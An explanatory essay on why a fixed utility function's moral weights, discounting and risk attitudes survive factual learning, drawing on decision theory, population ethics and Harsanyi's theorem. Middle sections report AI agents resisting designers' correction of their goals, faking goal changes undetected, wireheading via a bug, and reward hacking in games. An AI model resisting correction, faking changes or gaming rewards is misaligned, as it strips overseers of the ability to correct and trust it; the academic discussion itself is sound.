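# Moral errors that facts cannot correct: how a fixed utility function weighs people, populations, time and risk

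## Factual and moral errors in a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that an agent can use the numbers to rank its options. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose, moral philosophers use them to state when one outcome is better than another, and some writers on artificial intelligence use them to describe a machine's goals. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) considers a future AI whose goal system would be a utility function over states of affairs, unlike the reinforcement learning agents of the time, whose only goal was to maximise expected reward.

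Learning corrects the beliefs of an agent with a fixed utility function and so improves its plans, but it does not change the function. If the function gives too little weight to some creature's suffering or to the distant future, better beliefs may only make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing. Muehlhauser and Helm warned that a machine's skill at achieving its goals does not imply that it will be open to moral argument. The *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute lists several ways to give a powerful AI the wrong values, including the wrong theory of welfare, population ethics or decision theory. According to the agenda, any of these mistakes could make the future significantly worse.

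### Prospects and expected value

Agents rarely know which outcome an act will bring, so they choose between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected value is the average of its outcomes' numbers, each weighted by the outcome's probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 4 is less than 5, the walker should take the umbrella.

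That advice could be bad because the forecast is bad. If the true chance of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 7, and a better forecast corrects the mistake. The utilities could also be wrong, which a better forecast can't correct. The encyclopedia gives a second set of utilities that keeps the outcomes in the same order: 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 2 for wet. Under the original forecast, leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice reverses. The advice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes the advice, but other changes can.

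### Preference and moral value

Whether a utility function can be wrong depends on what it is meant to measure. Most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the orthodox theory as a minimal account of rationality, in which value means value according to the agent, and which desires are appropriate is a question outside the theory. A function of this kind can misdescribe the agent, but it can't weigh outcomes wrongly because it isn't meant to represent how they should be weighed. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and other philosophers use it to mean objective betterness. A utility function meant to measure moral value can measure it incorrectly.

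Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames real mistakes on the habit of using one word for both things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences between prospects obey certain axioms, some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility. Many economists went on to treat that function as a measure of how well off she is. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 that one could just as well square the scale and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of her utility, so the theorem gives the original scale no special ethical standing. Broome adds a case of his own. Suppose the goodness of a day is the number of hours a person spends thinking about philosophy. If utility measures her good, then one hour for sure is exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none, and it is quite plausible that the sure hour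 is better. (He thinks there is a stronger argument for equating the two than the economists' own, but one that can be resisted.)

A fixed utility function describes what an agent that acts on it will prefer. An observer can still ask whether those preferences match what is morally better.

### A formula that keeps facts and values apart

To say where such a mismatch lies, it helps to have a function whose parts can be inspected one at a time. Economists already have most of one. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998), in *Uncertainty and critical-level population principles*, worked out a family of rules for judging prospects in which both people's welfare and the number of people are uncertain. Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, write the family as the expectation of the sum of g(u_i) − g(c) over everyone who exists. Adding a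 weight for each individual, a discount for time and a curve for risk gives:

V = Σ_s p_s · φ( Σ_i w_i · β^(t_i) · [g(u_i) − g(c)] )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with one individual, i, who exists in one possible state of the world, s.

- **u_i** is the individual's welfare, meaning how well the life goes for the one who lives it. Zero marks a neutral life, which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, define as one that is as good for the person as a life without any experiences.
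- **g** is an increasing curve that converts welfare into moral value. If it is a straight line, a unit of welfare counts the same whoever gets it. If it flattens as it rises, as a square root does, the worse off have priority: lifting someone from 0 to 1 adds 1, and lifting someone from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16.
- **c** is the critical level, the welfare a new life must exceed for its addition to make the world better. A positive c does not recommend ending the lives of people below it. As Blackorby and colleagues point out, people who already exist stay in the sum, so cutting their welfare always lowers the total.
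- **β** is the discount factor and **t_i** the date of the life, in years from now. With β = 1 the date makes no difference. With β = 0.99 a life a century away counts for about 37 per cent of a life today.
- **w_i** is the weight on the individual's interests, which might differ between a human and a fish.

Adding up these terms gives a total for the state. The curve **φ** converts each state's total into a number, and these numbers are averaged using each state's probability, **p_s**, as its weight. A φ that flattens as it rises makes the agent averse to risk about how good the world as a whole will be. The shape of g also affects how the agent treats risk. If g is a square root and φ a straight line, a person with even chances of welfare 0 and 4 contributes 1 to the expected sum, while a person sure of 2 contributes 1.41.

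The time weights have a precedent in macroeconomics and climate economics. *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) notes that economists in these fields routinely add up people's welfare within each period and then take a weighted sum across periods, although the axioms in *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1995) rule out social discounting.

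The factual inputs are p_s, u_i, t_i and the list of who exists in each state. The other five symbols, w, g, c, β and φ, are value parameters, which no description of the world can determine, however detailed. Setting w and β to 1 and c to 0, and making g and φ linear, gives risk-neutral total utilitarianism, which ranks prospects by their expected sum of welfare. It is a convenient reference point because every parameter is at its simplest, but that simplicity is not a reason to think it true. The Global Priorities Institute lists the critical level, pure time preference and risk aversion among its open questions.

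In a small example, Ann and Bob are alive now and each is certain to have a welfare of 9, for a total of 18. Each row of the table offers an alternative with an expected total of 19, so an agent at the reference setting would take every one of them. In each row, changing a single parameter reverses that choice.

| Changed setting | Alternative on offer | Its value | Value of 9 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
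| w = 0.5 for Bob | Ann 5, Bob 14 | 12 | 13.5 |
| g = square root | Ann 19, Bob 0 | 4.36 | 6 |
| c = 2 | Ann 9, Bob 9, and a third person at 1 | 13 | 14 |
| β = 0.99 a year | Ann 9 now, Bob 10 but living a century later | 12.66 | 18 |
| φ = square root | Even chances of 19 each and 0 each | 3.08 | 4.24 |

Two agents could agree on every fact in the table and still choose differently in all five rows.

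The formula cannot represent some moral views, whatever its parameters. Average utilitarianism divides total welfare by the number of people who exist, so what one life contributes depends on how many others there are. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) discusses rank-discounted views, which weight people by their place in the order from worst off to best off. In the formula, w_i belongs to the individual and stays the same when other people's welfare changes. Leximin prefers whichever outcome is better for the worst-off person, looks to the second worst off only to break a tie, and so on up. Broome notes that no value function can represent this ordering. If leximin is correct, an agent that ranks all distributions of welfare by a single number will therefore get some of them wrong. The formula also has no term for anything besides welfare, such as justice or the survival of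 humanity for its own sake.

### The test for a moral error

A factual error is one that would disappear if the agent's beliefs about the world were true and complete, while a moral error would remain. These beliefs don't include beliefs about which moral view is right. An agent might well know what the best moral theory recommends and still have a utility function that doesn't reflect it.

A hypothetical agent must decide whether to permit a method of fishing that gives people 50 units of welfare in total. If fish can feel pain, each of 1,000 fish also loses 2 units. The agent's weight on fish is 0.01, and its other parameters are at the reference setting. At first it believes that fish feel nothing, so it estimates their loss at zero and permits the method. When it learns that fish do feel pain, it raises its estimate to 2,000 units. The weighted loss is 20 units, which is less than 50,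 so the agent still permits the method. It would have refused if the weight were above 0.025. The agent now has no false beliefs about the case, but its weight on fish is still 0.01.

This does not prove that 0.01 is too low. If fish matter that little, the agent's only mistake was about pain, and it has corrected that. The Global Priorities Institute likewise lists how animals matter and how to judge their wellbeing as separate questions. The test only distinguishes factual errors from moral ones, and one needs a moral view to say whether the agent has made a moral error.

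Applying the test takes some care, because a number like 0.01 can be a factual estimate. Suppose the designers picked it because they thought there was a 1 per cent chance that fish feel anything. They should then have put it in the probabilities, where evidence of pain would have pushed it towards 1. Once they have written it into w, evidence cannot change it, and a poor guess about fish has become a moral error. Designers might try to avoid this by making the weight rise with a creature's capacity for pain. Discoveries about fish would then change the weight, as they should, but not the rule that converts capacity into weight, which can also be mistaken.

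Treating u_i as a matter of fact also assumes some theory of welfare. An agent that counts only pleasure, when friendship and knowledge are also good for people, makes another error that facts cannot correct. The following sections set aside theories of welfare and cover only weighing, population, time and risk.

### What "error" means without moral facts

Calling a weight mistaken assumes some standard that it fails to meet. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true independently of what anyone thinks. For a realist, the standard is the correct weight, which may be hard to discover, and the weight of 0.01 is an error if it differs from the correct one.

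Anti-realists deny that there are such facts, but MacAskill gives them a way to make sense of moral error. They can replace the idea of the correct moral view with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. The weight on fish is then an error for an anti-realist if she would abandon it after such reflection.

The two standards are not quite equivalent, because the realist's is the same for everyone and the anti-realist's depends on who is reflecting. MacAskill says only that the translation usually works. If one designer would end up at 0.01 after reflection and another at 0.5, the same function is sound by the first designer's standard and badly wrong by the second's. The agent's own verdict can't settle the matter, because an agent that keeps its function however long it thinks would never find fault with it. For an anti-realist, the complaint has to come from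 the people whose considered values the function was supposed to serve.

Those people may also change their values because of what they learn. Someone who finds out that fish feel pain might come to care more about fish, and ideal reflection would presumably include such discoveries. The agent in the example made the same discovery but changed only its estimate of welfare.

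## Why learning facts leaves the function unchanged

An agent learns by changing the probability it assigns to each possible state of the world. When evidence arrives, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each state by how likely the evidence would be in that state, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. In symbols, p(s | e) = p(e | s) · p(s) / p(e), where s is a state and e is the evidence.

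Learning a fact changes only p_s in the formula for V. The other factual inputs, such as people's welfare and the dates of their lives, are fixed within each state. Suppose the agent in the fishing example begins with a 10 per cent probability that fish feel pain. It then reads about an experiment whose result had a 90 per cent chance if fish feel pain and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. The probability it assigns to fish feeling pain rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third. The expected loss to the fish rises from 200 units of welfare to about 667, but the agent's weight on fish stays at 0.01.

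The function also determines which facts the agent will try to find out. Suppose the agent gives fish a weight of 0.1 and the probability that they feel pain is again 10 per cent. Permitting the fishing has an expected value of 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 30, so the agent permits it. If it could first find out whether fish feel pain, it would permit the fishing only if they did not, for an expected value of 0.9 × 50 = 45. The answer is therefore worth 15 units to the agent. At a weight of 0.01, the agent permits the fishing whatever the answer is, so the answer is worth nothing to it. If that weight is too low, the agent neglects the pain of fish and has no reason to investigate it.

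Neither version of the agent would give up resources to learn the correct weight. Suppose an oracle knows it. The agent values the oracle's answer by how much it would improve the agent's choices, and it judges improvement by its present weight. By that measure, its best choice is the same whatever the oracle says, although the answer might still be useful as a clue to something else, such as what other people who consult the oracle will do. The same is true of β and φ. An agent can learn the odds of a gamble from a long run of coin tosses, but not how averse to risk it should be. An agent designed to be uncertain about its own function would value the oracle's answer.

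### Why the agent keeps its function

An agent that can rewrite its own program could in principle rewrite its utility function too. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would instead protect their utility functions from modification. To decide whether to adopt a new function, an agent has to predict what it would do afterwards and evaluate the results using the function it already has. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a malicious arsonist suggesting to a book-loving agent that it adopt the goal of burning books. The agent would then destroy the books it now loves, so it has every reason to refuse.

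An agent also resists changes to its discount factor. Suppose an agent with an annual discount factor of β = 0.99 can bring about either 10 units of welfare now or 20 units a century from now. It values the later benefit at about 7.3 units, so it chooses the 10. If someone proposes that it switch to β = 1, it predicts that it would then choose the later benefit. It refuses, because its present function values that benefit at less than the 10 units it would give up. An agent that starts with β = 1 refuses the opposite switch, because it would give up 20 units for 10. Both agents defend the factor they already have, so an agent's defence of its discount factor is no evidence that the factor is right.

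Hibbard (2012) proved a version of this result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. If another way of choosing had a strictly higher value than the agent's present one at some point, it would also have to do better at some later point. But the present way of choosing already picks the best option at every point, as measured by the present function, so no alternative can do better. Hibbard also explained why this argument doesn't stop the agent from improving its beliefs. The agent learns a better model of the world by asking what best explains its history, but it judges a new utility function or discount by the expected effects of adopting it, so past observations can correct its forecasts without counting against its discount factor.

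Whether an agent preserves its utility function depends on its design. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent. A "realistic" agent foresees how a change to its function would alter its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its current function. The paper proves that such an agent makes only essentially harmless changes to itself. An "ignorant" agent doesn't foresee the effect on its later choices, so it is indifferent to such changes and may make one by accident. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future with the function it will have at the time, so if it can, it installs one that gives every outcome the top score. In the paper's example, a chess program does this through a bug in its text interface and then has no reason to play well.

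The ignorant and hedonistic agents do change their functions, but not because the new ones are morally better. The realistic agent does best by its original function. For the same reason, as Everitt and colleagues point out, it would resist designers who had specified the function wrongly and wanted to change it.

### Changing the function to win a bargain

Even a realistic agent may have a reason to change its function when others can see what that function is. Hibbard's proof excludes this case by assuming that nothing in the environment can read the agent's program. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, giving the reward brings the AI no benefit. Alice can foresee this, so she has no reason to cooperate. If the AI visibly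 rewrites its function so that breaking a promise carries a large penalty, she can trust it, and the AI may end up better off by its original function. It can't get the same result by keeping the old function and promising to act differently, because Alice trusts it only once the function has changed.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines an AI devoted to preserving ecosystems that kidnaps a weaker AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The captor can read its prisoner's source code. If the prisoner adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The prisoner works out that adopting the new goal will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

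The prisoner has not discovered that ecosystems matter, though someone who cares about them may welcome the outcome. A captor that wanted to destroy ecosystems could have used the same heap to obtain the opposite change. Bargaining can also turn an agent against its original goal. In another case from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts half of the other's goal. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt both attitudes. They agree, because by their new functions the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The paperclip maximiser accepted both changes voluntarily and now opposes paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted. If it had started with the correct moral view, the same two bargains could have reversed that as well.

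The changes also depend on who has power. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI far stronger than everyone around it would have no need to change, and that an AI would prefer to fake a change if it could do so undetected. Fish can't offer anything in a bargain or threaten anyone, so this process would raise the weight on fish only if some powerful agent already cared about them.

### What consistency tests can catch

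Some faults in an agent's preferences can be identified without appealing to morality, because they make the agent worse off by its own standards. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay a dollar for each move to a city she prefers, three moves leave her where she started, three dollars poorer and willing to pay for the same moves again. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign Memphis a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis.

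Some ways of discounting lead to a similar loss. Suppose an agent gives welfare a weight of 1 this year, 0.5 next year and 0.45 the year after. It prefers 12 units of welfare in two years (valued at 5.4) to 10 units in one year (valued at 5), so it would pay a little to exchange the earlier benefit for the later one. A year from now, the 10 units would be immediate and valued at 10, while the 12 units would still be a year away and valued at 6, so the agent would pay to change back. Exponential discounting, which multiplies the weight by the same β for each year of delay, avoids this reversal whether β is 0.5, 0.99 or 1.

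Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares normally about his pains and pleasures, except those on future Tuesdays, is harder to classify. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, discusses Sharon Street's version, in which a woman called Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, unless she outwits her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment. Petersen concludes that her practical reasoning is incoherent.

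The incoherence arises because she changes her mind on the day. An agent that gave no weight to anyone's pain on a Tuesday, either in advance or on the day, would never reverse a plan or need thugs, so it would pass a consistency test.

The same is true of every setting of w, g, c, β and φ in the formula. If the agent counts dates from a fixed year, each outcome has one number that never changes. An agent that averages those numbers by probability cannot be led round a cycle or into a certain loss by its own standards, at least when it faces finitely many possible outcomes. The fishing agent avoids both with a weight of 0.01 on fish and would also avoid them with a weight of 0.5, although at most one of these weights can be correct. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's extreme example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering.

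### Whether intelligence leads to morality

A moral realist may doubt that an extremely intelligent agent could keep a mistaken function. Intelligent agents work out mathematical truths that they could never observe, and if there are objective truths about value, perhaps they would work those out too. On this view, Parfit's man is irrational, and a better reasoner in his position would start to care about what happens to him on Tuesdays. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would likewise realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, just as people sometimes reason their way out of an instinctive disgust.

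This conflicts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's answer to the Tuesday case, as Petersen reports it, is that the man could reason perfectly about means while lacking some sensitivity to objective reasons. Parfit stipulated that no false belief lies behind the man's choices, so if he is irrational, more information won't make him rational. The comparison with mathematics has a similar weakness. An agent that makes arithmetical mistakes will fail at its own projects, so it has a reason to improve its arithmetic whatever its goals are. Giving fish too little weight provides no such reason, because the agent still gets the results it was aiming for.

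In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung allows that a superintelligence might answer moral questions and write ethics papers better than any human, yet have no motive to act on its answers. Some philosophers think the ability and the motive are likely to come together. Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, an AI with high general intelligence might well acquire moral abilities too. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and an agent can have moral abilities without caring about what they reveal.

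Strong moral internalism denies that an agent can be indifferent in this way. It holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If this is true, and there are objective moral truths that can be known, a superintelligence would know them and so would apparently be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Probably fewer hold both views than those figures suggest, because realists are more inclined than others to reject internalism.

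Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict the effects of intelligence. Internalists have long had to account for amoralists, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. They usually accept that such people exist but deny that these people make genuine moral judgements. The professor may be using "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call obligatory. Strong internalists would say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting". Weaker forms of internalism offer even less protection, because some require motivation only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and many allow other motives to override it.

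An agent that ranks its options by V has no motive to choose a lower-ranked one. If strong internalism is true, such an agent cannot sincerely judge that fish deserve a weight of 0.5 while acting on a weight of 0.01. This inability might be a good reason to deny that the agent understands morality, but the agent would still act on a weight of 0.01.

Dung also finds some support for orthogonality in the way developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system can become very good at maximising almost any reward its developers choose. Some video-game agents have found ways to collect points without playing the game as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. He leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could each produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

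Petersen's argument for optimism doesn't rely on internalism. Most final goals are too complicated to program in advance. Even the goal of maximising paperclips leaves open whether staples or 20-nanometre clips count. An agent would therefore have to learn what its goal is, which raises a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. If the agent revises its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. He answers that the agent can fill in a vague goal by making its beliefs and aims fit together, because coherence is enough of a standard to guide its reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

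He then argues that an agent seeking coherence will start to consider other people's goals. Software can copy itself, so it has no sharp boundary between its future self and a descendant that pursues the same goals. Its human designers are similarly predecessors whose purposes it carries on, and their goals are connected with everyone else's. He thinks that working out a coherent set of goals from all of these plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

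Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, and this exception covers many value parameters. An agent might have to learn a great deal about what "welfare" means, but β = 0.99 is already precise. An agent that did look to human goals for guidance could also inherit human mistakes. If most people give fish too little weight, a coherent combination of their goals may well do the same.

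### If moral facts are natural facts

Some realists would object to how the formula separates facts from values. Naturalists such as Richard Boyd and Peter Railton hold that moral facts are natural facts, which people can investigate much as they investigate health. For Boyd, goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs and tend to support one another. Railton explains a person's good by what she would want for herself if she were fully informed, and moral rightness by what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. If either is right, a complete description of the world would contain the moral facts, possibly including the correct weight on fish.

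An agent could learn these facts without acting on them. Häggström considers two ways to interpret the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. It could mean that the killing would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce total pleasure minus suffering in the world. Both are claims about the world, and an AI whose only goal is to win at Go could investigate them. Whatever it found, its goal would still be to win at Go. Boyd and Railton can accept this, because both deny that moral knowledge necessarily motivates the person who has it.

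Naturalism does suggest a way to build an agent that would act on what it learned. In Hibbard's proposed designs, the utility function contains specifications, such as a description of a person whose health matters, and the agent matches them to things in its learned model of the world. If goodness is a natural property, designers could write a specification of it and leave the agent to discover what fits. The agent could then learn that fish deserve more weight much as it learns other facts. But the designers would have to choose the specification, and one based on Boyd's account of goodness might pick out a different property from one based on Railton's. If they chose the wrong one, further research would only improve the agent's knowledge of the wrong property.

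### Wanting whatever is best

People can change their values without learning anything new about the world. Someone who gives fish little moral weight might imagine feeling the same pain in a fish's body as in her own, and conclude that the shape of the body makes no difference. She changes her mind without learning anything about fish, because she is disposed to do so when an argument of this kind seems right to her.

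Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes two ways of wanting to do good. Alice might want to help the poor and believe that this is best, but she would keep helping them even if she learned that something else was better. Philosophers call this wanting the good de re, because she wants a particular thing that she takes to be good. Or she might want to do whatever is best, and help the poor because she currently thinks that is best. She then wants the good de dicto, and would change her behaviour if she changed her mind about what is best.

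An agent with 0.01 written into its function is like the first Alice. An agent with the de dicto motive would treat 0.01 as its current opinion and would pay the oracle for the correct weight. Häggström makes a similar distinction in his reply to the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had all along been to make paperclips until it found a worthier goal, according to some more fundamental measure of worth. Such an agent could correct a mistake about paperclips, but it would still rely on that measure.

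Humans often reconsider their goals, but Dung gives two reasons to doubt that an AI would. The true final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. Alternatively, humans may revise their final goals while AI systems do not, because training gives an AI its goals by a process separate from its reasoning. The second explanation leaves open whether developers could train an AI to want the good de dicto, that is, to want whatever turns out to be good.

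### Whether reflection would converge

Agents that want whatever is best will correct their moral errors only if reflection leads them to the right view. They could also reflect at length and still reach very different views. An essay from Forethought concludes that, even in reasonably good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

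There is some reason to expect moral views to converge. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, and some of their moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could settle many of these factual questions and point out errors of reasoning.

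Forethought replies that much of the present agreement is about things useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support better health care. With more advanced technology, they would want different things. A life designed purely for pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres are still close together whichever way they went, but after 100 miles even a small difference in direction leaves them far apart.

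This comparison works only if nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. If there is a moral truth and careful thought tends to lead towards it, people who start in different directions should gradually converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true. In that case they worry mainly about motivation, because the correct view might seem very strange to most people. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, and if such beliefs don't, people may learn the truth and ignore it. Many might not want to act on the conclusions of their own reflection in any case. For example, someone buying a birthday present for her partner might suspect that years of ethical thought would persuade her to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway.

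If there are no objective moral facts, the case for convergence is weaker, because people may disagree about what makes reflection ideal. They may give different weight to their initial intuitions or to a theory's simplicity, and may resolve conflicts among their values differently. Forethought calls these choices "free parameters" and finds more of them in ethics itself. Two people who both became classical utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences contain the most pleasure. If value has diminishing returns, people must also choose the exact mathematical form of the curve. In the formula for V, g and φ are such curves, and it is hard to see why people who began with different intuitions would all choose the same ones.

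Past moral progress is limited evidence that reflection will succeed. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which animals can't do. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought. A set of values can also spread for reasons unrelated to its truth. People who don't discount the future tend to save more, so over time they may come to control most of the world's wealth. Their success would not show that discounting is a mistake, and the essay leaves open the possibility that discounting is correct.

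In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wei Dai suggests that agreement about values would require a breakthrough on how to reflect that everyone finds convincing. Until then, the designers of an agent that wants whatever is best must choose how it will weigh intuitions and arguments, and they could get that wrong too.

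## Weighing one individual's interests against another's

When the same individuals will exist whatever an agent does, the critical level c does not affect its choices. If we leave aside timing and risk about the total, the only value parameters that then matter in the formula for V are the weight w on each individual and the curve g that converts welfare into moral value.

Suppose an agent can either prevent one individual from losing 100 units of welfare or prevent N others from losing 0.001 units each, but not both. An agent that adds up the losses helps the individual if N is below 100,000 and the others if N is above it. If it gives each of the others a tenth of the individual's weight, it switches at 1,000,000. Some philosophers believe it should never switch, because no number of such tiny losses could matter more than the large one.

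### Harsanyi's theorem

The classical utilitarians added up everyone's welfare with equal weights but gave little reason for adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Bentham told his readers to sum an act's effects on each person and never tried to justify the summing. The economist John Harsanyi offered a justification. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that philosophers now often state with three premises:

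- For each individual, the ranking of prospects from better to worse for that individual satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of prospects from better to worse overall satisfies the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This premise is known as ex ante Pareto, because it compares prospects before anyone knows how they will turn out.

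The axioms require, among other things, that any two prospects be comparable and that adding the same chance of a third prospect to both never change which is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a utility function can then represent each ranking by expected utility. The three premises together imply that overall value is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose only Ann and Bob exist. Each has a utility of 0 in their worst outcome and 1 in their best. Let M(a, b) be the overall value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, with M(0, 0) = 0 and M(1, 1) = 1.

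The first step compares two coin tosses. One gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. In both, Ann has an even chance of a or 0 and Bob has an even chance of b or 0, so by ex ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good. Their expected values must therefore be equal, which means M(a, b) = M(a, 0) + M(0, b).

The second step keeps Bob at 0. By the definition of Ann's scale, a utility of a is exactly as good for her as a gamble with probability a of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Since nothing changes for Bob, the gamble is also exactly as good overall, so M(a, 0) = a · M(1, 0). If w_A stands for M(1, 0) and w_B for M(0, 1), the same reasoning about Bob leads to the result:

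M(a, b) = w_A · a + w_B · b

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless, because an ethical theory can consider cases that are only logically possible.

The theorem does not fix the weights. In this example they must add up to 1, but weights of 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob satisfy all three premises, as do weights of 0.5 each. Ex ante Pareto rules out only zero and negative weights. An agent that gives fish a weight of 0.01 meets every premise, and so does an agent that leaves fish off its list of individuals. The result can be written as a plain sum if Ann's scale runs from 0 to 0.9 and Bob's from 0 to 0.1, but the units then contain the same weights. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

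Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Harsanyi's other well-known argument gets them from an imaginary observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. Ma and Safra (2017), in *Fairness and utilitarianism without independence*, point out that the observer's chances of being each person act as weights. An observer with a 90 per cent chance of being Ann would favour her, and one with no chance of being a fish would ignore fish. Both arguments for equal weights therefore rely on a moral premise about who should count equally.

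### What the utilities measure

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, which John Weymark later developed. The numbers in Harsanyi's theorem come from rankings of prospects, and the theorem does not show that they are proportional to welfare. If a person's utility is the square root of her welfare, then two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of 4.47, while one with 10 and one with 0 have a total of 3.16. Harsanyi's premises can therefore all be true when the equal outcome is better, even though total welfare is 10 units in both. This is the prioritarian view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is.

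Harsanyi seems not to have seen the force of this. He answered that Sen would have everyone maximise a sum of utilities but refuse to call them welfare, which he thought a cumbersome way to disguise utilitarianism. Greaves defends him better. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning. People could say that one life was better than another, but had no settled way to say that one improvement was twice as large as another. Similarly, a box "twice the size" of another could have twice the side length or twice the volume. On her view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable way to make "well-being" precise, so Sen and Weymark had no independent quantity to compare with his utilities. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, agreed that an earlier defence of Harsanyi by Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature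 of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he rejected the defence on normative grounds.

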